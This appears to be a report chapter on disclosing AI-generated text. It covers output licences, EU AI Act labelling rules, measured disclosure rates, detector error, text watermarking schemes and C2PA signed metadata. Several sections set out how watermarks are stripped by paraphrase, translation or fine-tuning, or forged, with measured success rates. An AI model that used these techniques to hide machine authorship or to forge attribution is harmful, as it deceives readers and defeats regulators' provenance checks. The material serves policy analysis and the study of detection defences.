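The publisher in the example case can keep his copy of the model private, but publishing the article is subject to separate rules. A model's provider may limit what users do with its output, and the law may require a label on some generated text. Journals, booksellers and newspapers may also require contributors to declare their use of AI, but the publisher runs his own website, so he doesn't face that requirement.

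### Output terms

Companies that sell hosted models generally claim no ownership of the output, but they restrict how customers use it. Henderson and Lemley collected clauses from 2023 and 2024 that forbid customers to train rival models. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Microsoft's terms went further and barred them from using Copilot's data to improve "any other AI service", which would seem to include non-competing services, such as a spam filter.

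Some open-weight models carry similar terms. The licence for Llama 2 forbade using its output to improve any other large language model. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama". People who download a derivative can see from its name where it came from, but the name doesn't help readers of generated text.

Other clauses deal with honesty towards readers. OpenAI's March 2023 terms prohibited customers from falsely presenting output as human-written, and Meta's use policy for Llama 2 listed the same conduct as a form of deception. These clauses forbid false claims, but it is less clear that they require publishers to disclose that text was generated. A publisher who invents a reporter's name for the byline has probably broken them, while one who omits the byline may not have.

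The 2022 licence for BLOOM, an open-weight model from the BigScience research project, prohibits users from publishing generated content "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated". The small lab's licence has a similar rule that covers only political text.

### Why the terms do not follow the text

In property law, some promises "run with the land". If a plot's owner promises not to build above two storeys, for example, the promise can bind everyone who later buys the plot. Henderson and Lemley point out that output terms don't "run with" the output in this way, so they bind at most the people who dealt with the AI company.

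If a customer posts a thousand of a model's answers on a public forum, he may have broken the contract, depending on why he posted them. But a rival developer that never opened an account has not agreed to the contract, even if it trains a model on those answers. A website that copies a generated news story and drops the notice that AI wrote it has not agreed to any terms either.

Developers have suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but suspension works only for hosted models. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice that their providers' terms prohibited, so some providers had not tried to enforce those terms technically.

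### Licences attached to the text itself

A condition could reach later readers if its author attached it to the text instead of the model. Creative Commons licences do this for photographs and articles: anyone who republishes a work, wherever they found it, has to credit the author and keep the licence notice. A similar licence for AI-generated text could require every republisher to keep a notice that a model wrote it.

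That kind of licence depends on copyright, and purely generated text may have none. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not normally give a person enough control over the result to be its author. People can still claim copyright in what they add, such as passages they wrote or a creative arrangement of generated material. In 2023 the Office accepted a claim to the words and layout of a comic book but not to the individual pictures, which the author had made with the image generator Midjourney. British law is unusual in protecting computer-generated works without a human author, and the government has consulted on ending that protection.

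If the publisher's article came straight from the model, probably nobody could license it in the United States, and another website could copy it word for word without a disclosure notice. If he rewrote half of it, he probably owns the copyright in his own sentences and could license them on the condition that reusers disclose the model's role, but he chose not to disclose it himself. The lab wants disclosure but owns no copyright in either version. Even a valid licence would not stop another site from reporting the same election in different words, because copyright doesn't cover facts.

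### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

A law can bind publishers who haven't agreed to any terms. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional activity. The duty is the same for hosted and downloaded models, and a free licence doesn't remove it.

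Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article, a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall, which excludes a message to a small private group. Matters of public interest can be local, and one of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Fantasy novels fall outside the rule. So do most advertisements, unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety.

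Generated text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. MJRC's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), a research project description, also treats both conditions as necessary. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts, rather than just correct the grammar. The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

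The purpose of the exemption is a little puzzling. According to the code of practice that accompanies the article, the label is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But a fact check makes a text more trustworthy without changing its origin. The exemption makes sense if the label is a warning about unchecked text. If readers have an interest in knowing that a machine wrote what they are reading, the exemption keeps that from them in many of the cases where they would least suspect it, such as in an established newspaper.

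### The label and the paperwork

In June, the European Commission (2026) published a code for marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. One half covers how AI developers should add marks that software can detect, and the other covers how deployers should label deepfakes and text.

A deployer who signs must use an icon or label built around the letters "AI". For text, it can go near the headline or at the top, where readers will see it without clicking. The Commission offers free icons, including one that reads "AI generated" and one that reads "AI modified". In user tests, people noticed and understood icons better when the icons included an explanatory word.

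Signatories that want to use the exemption must publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility and keep an overview of the staff and procedures they use for review. Media companies that already follow press standards can rely on their existing procedures. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions objected that the documentation rules in the code's first draft would be hard to follow and would create problems for constitutionally protected freedoms. The final code does not require a record of each article's review. This spares newsrooms a good deal of paperwork but leaves an authority with less to examine when it doubts that anyone checked a particular story.

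The code also defines the text that needs a label more narrowly than the Act does. It covers only text that has had no human review and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility, whereas the Act requires a label if either is missing. A website owner who accepts responsibility for articles he never checks would therefore seem to fall outside the code's definition but still break the law by leaving them unlabelled. The Act prevails, since the code cannot change it.

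Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For small companies, the Act caps fines at the lower of the two, so a local publisher with a turnover of €200,000 would face a fine of at most €6,000.

### The council election story under the exemption

Suppose the publisher works in the EU and earns money from advertising on his site, so he counts as a deployer. His article is on an open website and concerns a local election, a matter of public interest. Whether he must label the article depends on what he did before posting it.

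| What the publisher did | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| Posted the article as the model wrote it | Yes |
| Corrected the spelling and grammar | Yes |
| Had a second model check it and skimmed the result | Yes |
| Rewrote half of it for style without checking the facts | Yes |
| Knew local politics, checked the facts against reliable sources, and took responsibility under his own name | No |
| Did all of that, then had the model rework the substance | Yes |

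An anonymous site is a harder case. The Act requires only that somebody holds the responsibility, but the Commission says that this person's identity and contact details "should" be easy to find. A publisher who checked everything but hid his name could argue that he met the legal condition, though he would have trouble persuading an authority without identifying himself.

If he wrote about the council purely as a hobby, he might not be a deployer, in which case the duty would not apply to him.

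European law does not require publishers to disclose AI-generated text if they have checked it, but the lab's licence requires disclosure however carefully they edit. For publishers who check nothing, the law is stricter than any contract, because they never saw the licence. To enforce the law, an authority has to find out that AI wrote the article and that the publisher did not review it, and only the publisher knows both.

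### Rules at journals, preprint servers, booksellers and newsrooms

Academic journals have moved towards requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. At the *Journal of Econometrics*, authors who used AI to prepare a paper must say which tool they used and why, and take full responsibility for the content, in a statement that appears in the published article (quoted in Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*). The publisher Springer has told at least one editorial board that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants every journal and conference in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements.

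Preprint servers publish papers before peer review, so they have less opportunity to check them. The largest, arXiv, has asked authors since 2023 to report significant use of text-generating AI. In late 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting survey and position papers that had not passed peer review, because it was receiving too many, a large share of them written with AI. The second rule works even if authors lie about using AI, but it also excludes unreviewed papers written entirely by people.

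Since 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service has required authors to tell the company if AI generated a book's text, even if they edited it heavily afterwards. Amazon did not share these disclosures with customers when it introduced the rule. European law instead requires deployers to tell readers that text is AI-generated unless someone has properly reviewed it. The Commission's examples of text that needs a label include an unreviewed, AI-generated book about climate change that its author sells online.

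Few newspapers publish their rules on AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* looked for policies at 200 newspapers that had each published at least one article flagged by an AI detector, and found none at 186 of them. Twelve had a public policy allowing AI, typically with disclosure, and two banned it. Since the two newspapers with bans had also published flagged articles, either someone broke the rule or the detector made a mistake.

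### How often writers disclose

Only 7 of those 200 flagged articles disclosed that AI had helped to write them. The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one made-up or false claim in 41 of the articles classed as AI-generated and in 5 of those classed as human-written. An editor who had done the fact check that European law expects would probably have caught many of those errors.

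Mathematicians disclose AI use far more often, and the practice spread quickly. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, when 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), a mathematician read all 152 new papers in two fields from one week of September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it for other purposes such as language, 6 stated that the authors had not used it, and 85 did not mention AI use.

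Disclosures rise both when more people use AI and when more users admit it, and these figures don't separate the two. The 85 papers without a disclosure could all be by authors who used no AI, or by authors who used a great deal. Requiring every author to state whether they used AI would remove this ambiguity. It would also force an author who wanted to hide AI use to lie in writing, which is riskier than omitting a disclosure.

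De Bie wrote to the authors behind all 152 papers and asked for a statement. He had received 33 replies when he published his results, and several authors promised to add a statement. Some refused on principle to name the model they had used. A polite request from a colleague evidently has some effect, but De Bie dropped his plan to continue for a second week because it took too much time.

Across science, disclosure was very rare until recently. He and Bu (2025) examined 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI use, although 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had AI policies. That percentage understates how often authors who used AI disclosed it, because many of the papers may have involved no AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) gives a more useful figure for papers suspected of AI writing, about one in 40 of which included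 a disclosure.

He and Bu also found that AI use grew about as fast at journals with AI policies as at those without. This is weak evidence against the policies, because most of them ask authors to disclose AI use rather than avoid it. The low rate of disclosure is much stronger evidence against them.

Fear of stigma is a plausible reason for the silence. The newspaper researchers cite a survey in which 76% of Americans called it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI had made what they were reading or viewing. In another, only 19% of people were comfortable with news made mostly by AI. Experiments have found that readers trust an article less once they learn that a machine wrote it. Publishers who disclose AI use therefore lose trust that they could usually have kept by hiding it. Mathematicians may find disclosure easier because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on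 who found it, and because so many of their colleagues now disclose.

### What detector error does to these figures

The newspaper audit and the estimate of one in 40 both depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text. A detector can flag human writing by mistake, and it can miss AI writing. If it flags a share *q* of all articles, wrongly flags a share *f* of human-written ones and catches a share *s* of AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written articles is

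*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Pangram, the detector in the newspaper audit, flagged 9.1% of articles. To estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing, the researchers ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before the release of ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. They give no comparable figure for how much AI-written text it catches. unslop (2026), which makes another detector, says its product catches 85% of AI-written academic text. If Pangram caught the same percentage of AI-written news articles, the true share of AI-written articles would be about 10.6%. If a detector with the same 85% detection rate wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a 9.1% flag rate would imply a true share of only about 5%.

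False alarms therefore hardly affect the newspaper total. At a rate of 0.1%, they would account for about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles. Missed articles are a bigger uncertainty. When the researchers ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles, its results matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. The researchers think the two detectors differ mainly in how they classify articles that mix human and AI writing.

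Mixed articles matter for disclosure because they made up 43% of those flagged. The "mixed" label cannot show whether a reporter used AI to polish a few paragraphs or to draft half the story, and many publishers' rules treat these differently. Pangram can also flag a passage that the reporter quoted from an AI-written press release.

Even a perfect detector of generated text could not show that a publisher had broken Article 50(4), because the exemption depends on what people did with the text after it was generated. An authority investigating the council election story would need other evidence that nobody had checked it, such as an invented quotation from a candidate.

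## Watermarks in generated text

A detector such as Pangram can only estimate from style whether a model wrote a text. A watermark makes generated text easier to recognize because it leaves a pattern in the word choices that someone with a secret key can measure. Watermarking works fairly well on a hosted model, but people can modify their copies of an open-weight model, and the changes often remove the pattern.

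### How a secret key changes word choices

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary that often contains 50,000 tokens or more. For each new token, the software

1. runs the model on the text so far, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary;
2. turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total;
3. picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

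*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a watermark that changes the model's token scores before the software turns them into probabilities. The software uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and adds a fixed bonus, *δ*, to the score of every green token. The lists change from token to token, but the same key and previous token always produce the same lists. Somebody with the key can therefore rebuild the lists later and count the green tokens in a text without the model.

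Suppose a model describing a council meeting assigns a 50% probability each to "long" and "lengthy" as the next word. If only "lengthy" is green and *δ* is 2, its probability rises to 88%. The bonus matters much less when one token is almost certain. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" but is red, its chance is still 93% even if every alternative receives the bonus. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices that make little difference to the reader.

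### The test and its false alarms

People who write without the key also use green tokens, but only about as often as chance predicts. The test measures the excess:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)),

where *G* is the number of green tokens in the text, *T* is the total number of tokens checked, and *g* is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Chance alone would produce about *gT* green tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that number.

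If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 in a text of that length, *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. If an editor then replaces half of the text with unmarked words, the remaining 100 tokens should include about 65 green ones and the new words about 50. The total is then 115, and *z* is about 2.1. The table gives the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high.

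| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, unedited | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Marked, half replaced | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 59 |
| Longer text, half replaced | 800 | 460 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |

The difference between these rates matters a lot to anyone who checks many texts. If none of the 186,000 articles in the newspaper audit had a watermark, a threshold of 4.2 would wrongly flag about two of them, and a threshold of 2.1 would flag more than 3,000. The last row shows that length can make up for editing, because the excess of green tokens grows faster than the random variation as a text gets longer. Short texts are therefore hard to test, and the EU's code of practice exempts those under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

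The figure of 115 assumes that the editor replaced one continuous block. If the editor replaced every second word instead, each surviving word would follow a new one. The detector would then rebuild the wrong list for every surviving word and find about 100 green tokens, as in unmarked text.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a stronger mark than the one in this example. Their 200-token marked texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average. With a threshold of 4, which gives a false alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000, they detected 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts they missed were predictable passages, including some the model had memorised, where it had little choice of words. Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times will look marked unless the detector counts the pair only once.

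### SynthID-Text and its live trial

Adding a bonus to green tokens slightly lowers the quality of the text, because the model uses less likely words more often. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid this. The method, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), chooses each token through a knockout tournament.

In a version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates for the next token according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the previous four tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the higher scorer from each pair, breaking ties at random, until one is left. That candidate becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. To test a text,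 a detector recalculates the scores of its tokens and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text.

To see how this differs from a green list, suppose the model gives "long" a probability of 90% and "lengthy" 10%. The table shows how often the software would choose "long" with a bonus of 2 and with a single tournament round.

| Word the key favours | Green list | Tournament |
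|---|---|---|
| "Long" | 98.5% | 99% |
| "Lengthy" | 55% | 81% |
| Both or neither | 90% | 90% |
| Average over all cases | 83% | 90% |

The key favours both words or neither in half of all cases. With the tournament, the key's effects cancel out on average, so the model uses "long" as often as it would without a watermark, whereas the green list makes "long" less common.

Google tested the method on its Gemini chatbot by sending a random share of users' requests to a watermarked version. Dathathri and colleagues compared ratings for about 20 million responses. The watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, differences small enough to be chance. In a separate experiment with 3,000 questions, raters saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and had no significant preference. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not bother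 users. The live trial did not measure how often a detector could find the watermark after people had edited the responses and posted them elsewhere.

Anthropic now uses a version of the same method. The company says it introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). By December the watermark covered models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

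A positive result means only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. If a reporter writes an article in Polish and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the translation is marked throughout. If Claude only corrects the reporter's punctuation, it may change too little for the mark to be detected. The mark does not identify the customer.

### Checking a mark without the key

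Anthropic offers its text detector to selected organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Other people need another way to find out whether a provider marks its text.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark from the outside by having the model write a number and then choose one of four fruits. Since the mark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the choice of fruit in a consistent direction. A published test of this kind detected the mark in a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked, but in ten different set-ups it never found one in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

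A redesigned test found a shift on Fable but none on two other Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some final digits more often than others, which could have distorted the result. The audit was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An unmarked open-weight model could also produce a shift just as large. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic marked the two comparison models and one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests. The watermark therefore probably caused Fable's shift, but outsiders cannot rely on such tests to catch a provider that has stopped marking its text.

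### Marks trained into the weights

The software that adds a SynthID or green-list mark is separate from the model. As Tse and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can run the model without it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the weights so that the model produces the marked words more often without the software.

One approach, distillation, trains a copy of the model to imitate a version that uses the green-list software, until the copy favours green tokens without the software. Another, GaussMark, adds small secret random numbers to some of the weights. To test a text, the developer uses the original model to calculate whether changing the weights in the direction of those numbers would make the text more likely. A third, called Unremovable, adds a component to the end of the model that gives each token a fixed random bonus or penalty. Popular open-weight models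 normally have no such component, so a user can easily find it and switch it off.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether these marks survive the changes people commonly make to downloaded models. They marked Llama 2 7B, changed it in different ways, and had each changed version write 100 news-style passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of passages detected with the detector set to flag 5% of unmarked texts by mistake.

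| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Compressed to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 75% | 69% | 67% |

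Compressing the model hardly affects the marks, because compression is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning on web text quickly ruins all three marks, even when nobody is trying to remove them. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, did less damage. After 500 steps of LoRA on web text, the detection rate for the distilled mark was 76%.

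Fine-tuning weakens the watermark most in the kind of text used for the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, detection fell much further in mathematical text than in news. This works against the small lab in the example case, because the re-uploader fine-tuned the lab's model on local newspapers and the publisher uses it to write local news.

Longer training makes a watermark more durable. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into a GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they could still detect the watermark in 84% of the model's texts, compared with 73% for the usual method. The gain is modest for more than 200 times as much training text, and GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

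### Newer marks and their cost in quality

Researchers usually use perplexity to measure how much a watermark reduces the quality of text. Perplexity is roughly how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower is better, although dull text can also have low perplexity.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts from GaussMark and trains the model further, rewarding text that carries a strong mark and penalising text that departs from good writing. On news text from Llama 2 7B, with 1% false alarms, it detected 98.2% of marked texts, compared with 71.2% for GaussMark. Perplexity rose from 6.55 without a mark to 6.75 with MarkTune, and to 8.14 with the strongest green-list setting tested. On mathematics and coding tests, MarkTune came first or second among the three trained-in marks compared. The paper reports that substantial detection remained after 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning,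 and that the mark faded no faster than its rivals.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, train the model and its detector together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model has learned. They also train the mark to withstand changes that would otherwise erase it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they detected 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods they tested detected 48% and 23%. Perplexity was on average 20.5% lower than with the strongest of those methods, which is an improvement but doesn't show how much the new mark reduces text quality.

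*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports the most promising results so far. Its method changes only the model's last layer, which scores each possible next token. The new layer contains many green lists and selects among them by the meaning of the text so far, so a sentence and its paraphrase tend to get similar lists. The watermark had no measurable effect on three standard tests of ability. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, the researchers still detected the watermark in 100% of its news text with 1% false alarms, but in only about 70% of its answers to instructions. Longer training on web text also weakened the watermark, though less than the other watermarks they tested.

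OpenStamp's detector scores a text by comparing how likely it is under the marked and the original model. The developer has to keep the original weights private, since anyone who had both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. The method is therefore unsuitable for a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Unmarked texts from different sources also score differently, so a given score does not correspond to a fixed false alarm rate, as a given *z* does.

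Merging a watermarked model with another model can also weaken the watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a way to train the watermark while simulating such mergers. This consistently made the watermark more durable than ordinary distillation did, without reducing the model's quality.

These studies use different models, training settings and false alarm rates, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the watermarks. A false alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for many purposes. Research has progressed since early 2025, but no study has shown that any of these watermarks survives long, ordinary fine-tuning at a false alarm rate that a newspaper or a court could accept.

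### The argument that no watermark can be strong

Better engineering may have a limit. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that a strong watermark, one that nobody can remove without making the text worse, is impossible under fairly general conditions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An attacker can tell whether an edited text is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
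2. The attacker can make small random changes that usually preserve this quality.
3. A series of such changes can lead from any good response to any other, and after enough of them the result depends hardly at all on the starting point.
4. The detector rarely flags good text that has no watermark.
5. An attacker who keeps changing the text, and discards every change that makes it worse, will therefore end up with a good text that the detector rarely flags.

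The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. Mathematically, the attack is a random walk over all the good responses to a prompt, starting from the watermarked text.

The fourth premise is hard to reject, because a detector that often flagged unmarked text would be useless. The first is more doubtful. A small change to the council election story could give a candidate the wrong number of votes, and an attacker who didn't know the result might not notice the error. But a dishonest publisher may not mind such errors, and checking a text against known facts is usually easier than writing a good text.

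Another possible objection to the third premise is that some texts have very few good versions. A line of computer code may work in only one form, so an attacker making small changes would have no other working version to reach. This does not help the watermark much, because a mark needs the same freedom of wording as the attacker, and a text with only one acceptable version can't carry one.

The strongest objection is that the walk, though it eventually succeeds, could take a very large number of changes. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested this and found that texts still bore traces of the original after hundreds of edits. Automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and in only 10% when people checked that the text was still good.

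These results suggest that the random walk is not a practical way to remove a watermark. They are much less reassuring about removal in general, because an attacker can have another model rewrite the whole text at once. The attacker also only needs to weaken the mark enough to bring the score below the detector's threshold.

### Measured rates of removal and forgery

Zhao and colleagues tested how often they could still detect a watermark in 200-token news texts from Llama 2 7B after several kinds of rewriting. The table gives the percentage of texts detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

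| Treatment of the text | Green list (strong setting) | SynthID-Text | GaussMark | MarkTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 71.2% | 98.2% |
| Half the words replaced by synonyms | 12.6% | 14.0% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Light paraphrase by a model | 32.2% | 55.2% | 24.0% | 83.6% |
| Heavy paraphrase by a model | 3.2% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 27.0% |
| Translation into French and back | 44.8% | 61.2% | 43.6% | 83.4% |

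Heavy paraphrase defeated every method most of the time, and it damaged the text less than replacing words one by one. MarkTune did best against paraphrase, but its inventors ran the comparison, and one of them had also helped invent GaussMark. OpenStamp's developers report detecting 91% of paraphrased texts from the same model, but they used a different paraphraser, so the figure doesn't show that OpenStamp is better. All these texts were short, and longer ones would probably have been easier to detect.

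Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point when a person does the rewriting, but a weak one when another model does, because the new text is also AI-generated.

Forgery means producing text that a detector wrongly attributes to a watermarked model. A forger might use it to make a company appear responsible for a defamatory article, or to discredit something a person really wrote. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in 2024 that an attacker could forge or remove several leading watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery and removal among the limitations of methods like theirs.

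A false alarm rate of 1 in 90,000 therefore measures only how often innocent text would score that high by chance, not how often somebody would imitate the watermark on purpose.

Forging a watermark takes hardly any skill with an open-weight model. Gloaguen and colleagues note that anyone can get the model to write harmful text, which will then carry a genuine mark. The mark can link a text to the model or one of its derivatives, but not to the developer or any particular user.

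### Detectors and logs that need no watermark

Two other methods can identify generated text without a watermark. A detector such as Pangram looks for features common in AI writing, and a provider can log everything its model writes and search the log for a match.

| Method | What it requires | Works on text from a private copy? | Can identify the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A marked model and usually a secret key | Only if the mark is in the weights and has survived | No |
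| Detector without a mark | Examples of human and AI writing | Yes, with errors | No |
| Provider's log | A record of past responses | No | Yes, if the log links responses to accounts |

Of the three methods, only a detector of unmarked text needs no cooperation from whoever ran the model. It therefore suited the newspaper audit, whose researchers didn't know which models the newspapers had used. According to Dathathri and colleagues, such detectors perform poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others. They also need regular retraining, and detection may become harder as models write more like people. A watermark doesn't depend on any difference in quality between human and machine writing.

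Logs are best at recognising exact copies. A provider that finds an identical 300-word passage in its records has better evidence than any statistical score, and it may also know who requested the passage. The EU code lists logging as an optional addition to watermarks. Another option it lists is fingerprinting, in which the provider stores a condensed description of each text and can use it to recognise the text even after some changes. But a complete log would include users' medical questions and private letters, and an investigator would have to ask every provider separately.

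### Testing the council election story

The small lab's ability to detect its mark in the publisher's article depends first on where it put the mark. If the lab added the mark with software separate from the model, the publisher is almost certainly running its copy without that software, so the article will score like any unmarked text.

Suppose the lab trained a green-list mark into the weights instead, and 65% of the model's tokens were originally green. The re-uploader's fine-tuning might have reduced this to 55%. An unedited article of 800 tokens would then contain about 440 green ones, giving a *z* of 2.8. If the publisher rewrote half of it in one block, the expected *z* would fall to 1.4. Unmarked text scores at least that high about one time in 13, so the lab could not reasonably accuse anybody on that evidence.

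The lab would have a much better chance if it tested the whole website. Twenty such articles contain 16,000 tokens, of which about 8,400 would be green, and the combined *z* would be 6.3. A score that high would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. The lab would have to choose the articles before seeing their scores. It would also have to count each repeated phrase only once, because local news is full of them. It could then say with some confidence that somebody had used its model, or a derivative, to write for the site.

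## Signed metadata and labels on generated content

Metadata is stored alongside the content in a file, like the date and camera model that a phone saves with a photograph, whereas a watermark alters the words or pixels. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so a creator's name recorded there is weak evidence of who made the file. A digital signature makes such edits detectable, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record. Signed metadata therefore works best when the people who handle a file want to keep the metadata.

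### How C2PA records a picture's history

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations set up in 2021. The publisher in the example case might illustrate his council election story with a picture from a hosted image generator that follows this standard.

1. The generator writes a list of statements about the picture, including the name of the tool, the time and the fact that an AI model made it. It also computes a hash, a number that changes completely if anybody alters a single pixel. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key and stores them in the file, with a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
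2. The publisher crops the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program adds a new record that mentions the crop, contains a new hash and refers back to the old record. It signs this with its own key.
3. A reader's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature. It also checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate, and then displays the picture's history.

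If someone retouches the picture in a program that ignores the standard but leaves the record in place, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. With the usual 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered picture matches by accident is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the picture's metadata and that the picture has not changed since, but the metadata can still be false. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken. He loaded an unsigned image and used the camera's multiple-exposure function to copy it into a new photograph, which the camera then signed. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

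Content with accurate signed metadata can still mislead. A genuine photograph of an empty polling station keeps its valid signature even if its caption falsely claims that nobody voted all day. A missing signature means very little, because most cameras and programs have never added one.

Someone who runs a downloaded image model also chooses the software that writes the signed metadata, and can leave the metadata out. If the developer supplied a signing key with the model, the user could extract the key and sign anything.

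### Screenshots, re-encoding and plain text

TechInformed explains that C2PA makes tampering evident but does not prevent people from removing metadata. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file without the record. A website that compresses images also creates new files, which lack the record unless the site's software copies it over. Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* mentions screenshots and uploads to certain platforms as easy ways to strip metadata. People can therefore remove a record without meaning to hide anything.

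C2PA's remedy for stripped metadata is to keep a copy of the record in a separate database. Software can then find the copy through an invisible watermark in the picture or by matching the picture to a stored fingerprint. This helps with screenshots, but somebody has to maintain the database, and the watermark must still be readable or the fingerprint must still match.

Plain text has no place to store metadata. A chatbot's answer is a string of characters, and when the publisher pastes it into his website, only the characters are copied. A PDF, a Word document or a web page can hold metadata, but it is lost when somebody copies just the text. Software can hide data in invisible characters between the letters, but a simple script can delete them.

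### Article 50(2) and the provider half of the EU code

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI output. Providers are those who develop these systems and put them on the market or into use under their own name. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only help with standard editing, or barely change the user's material, are exempt.

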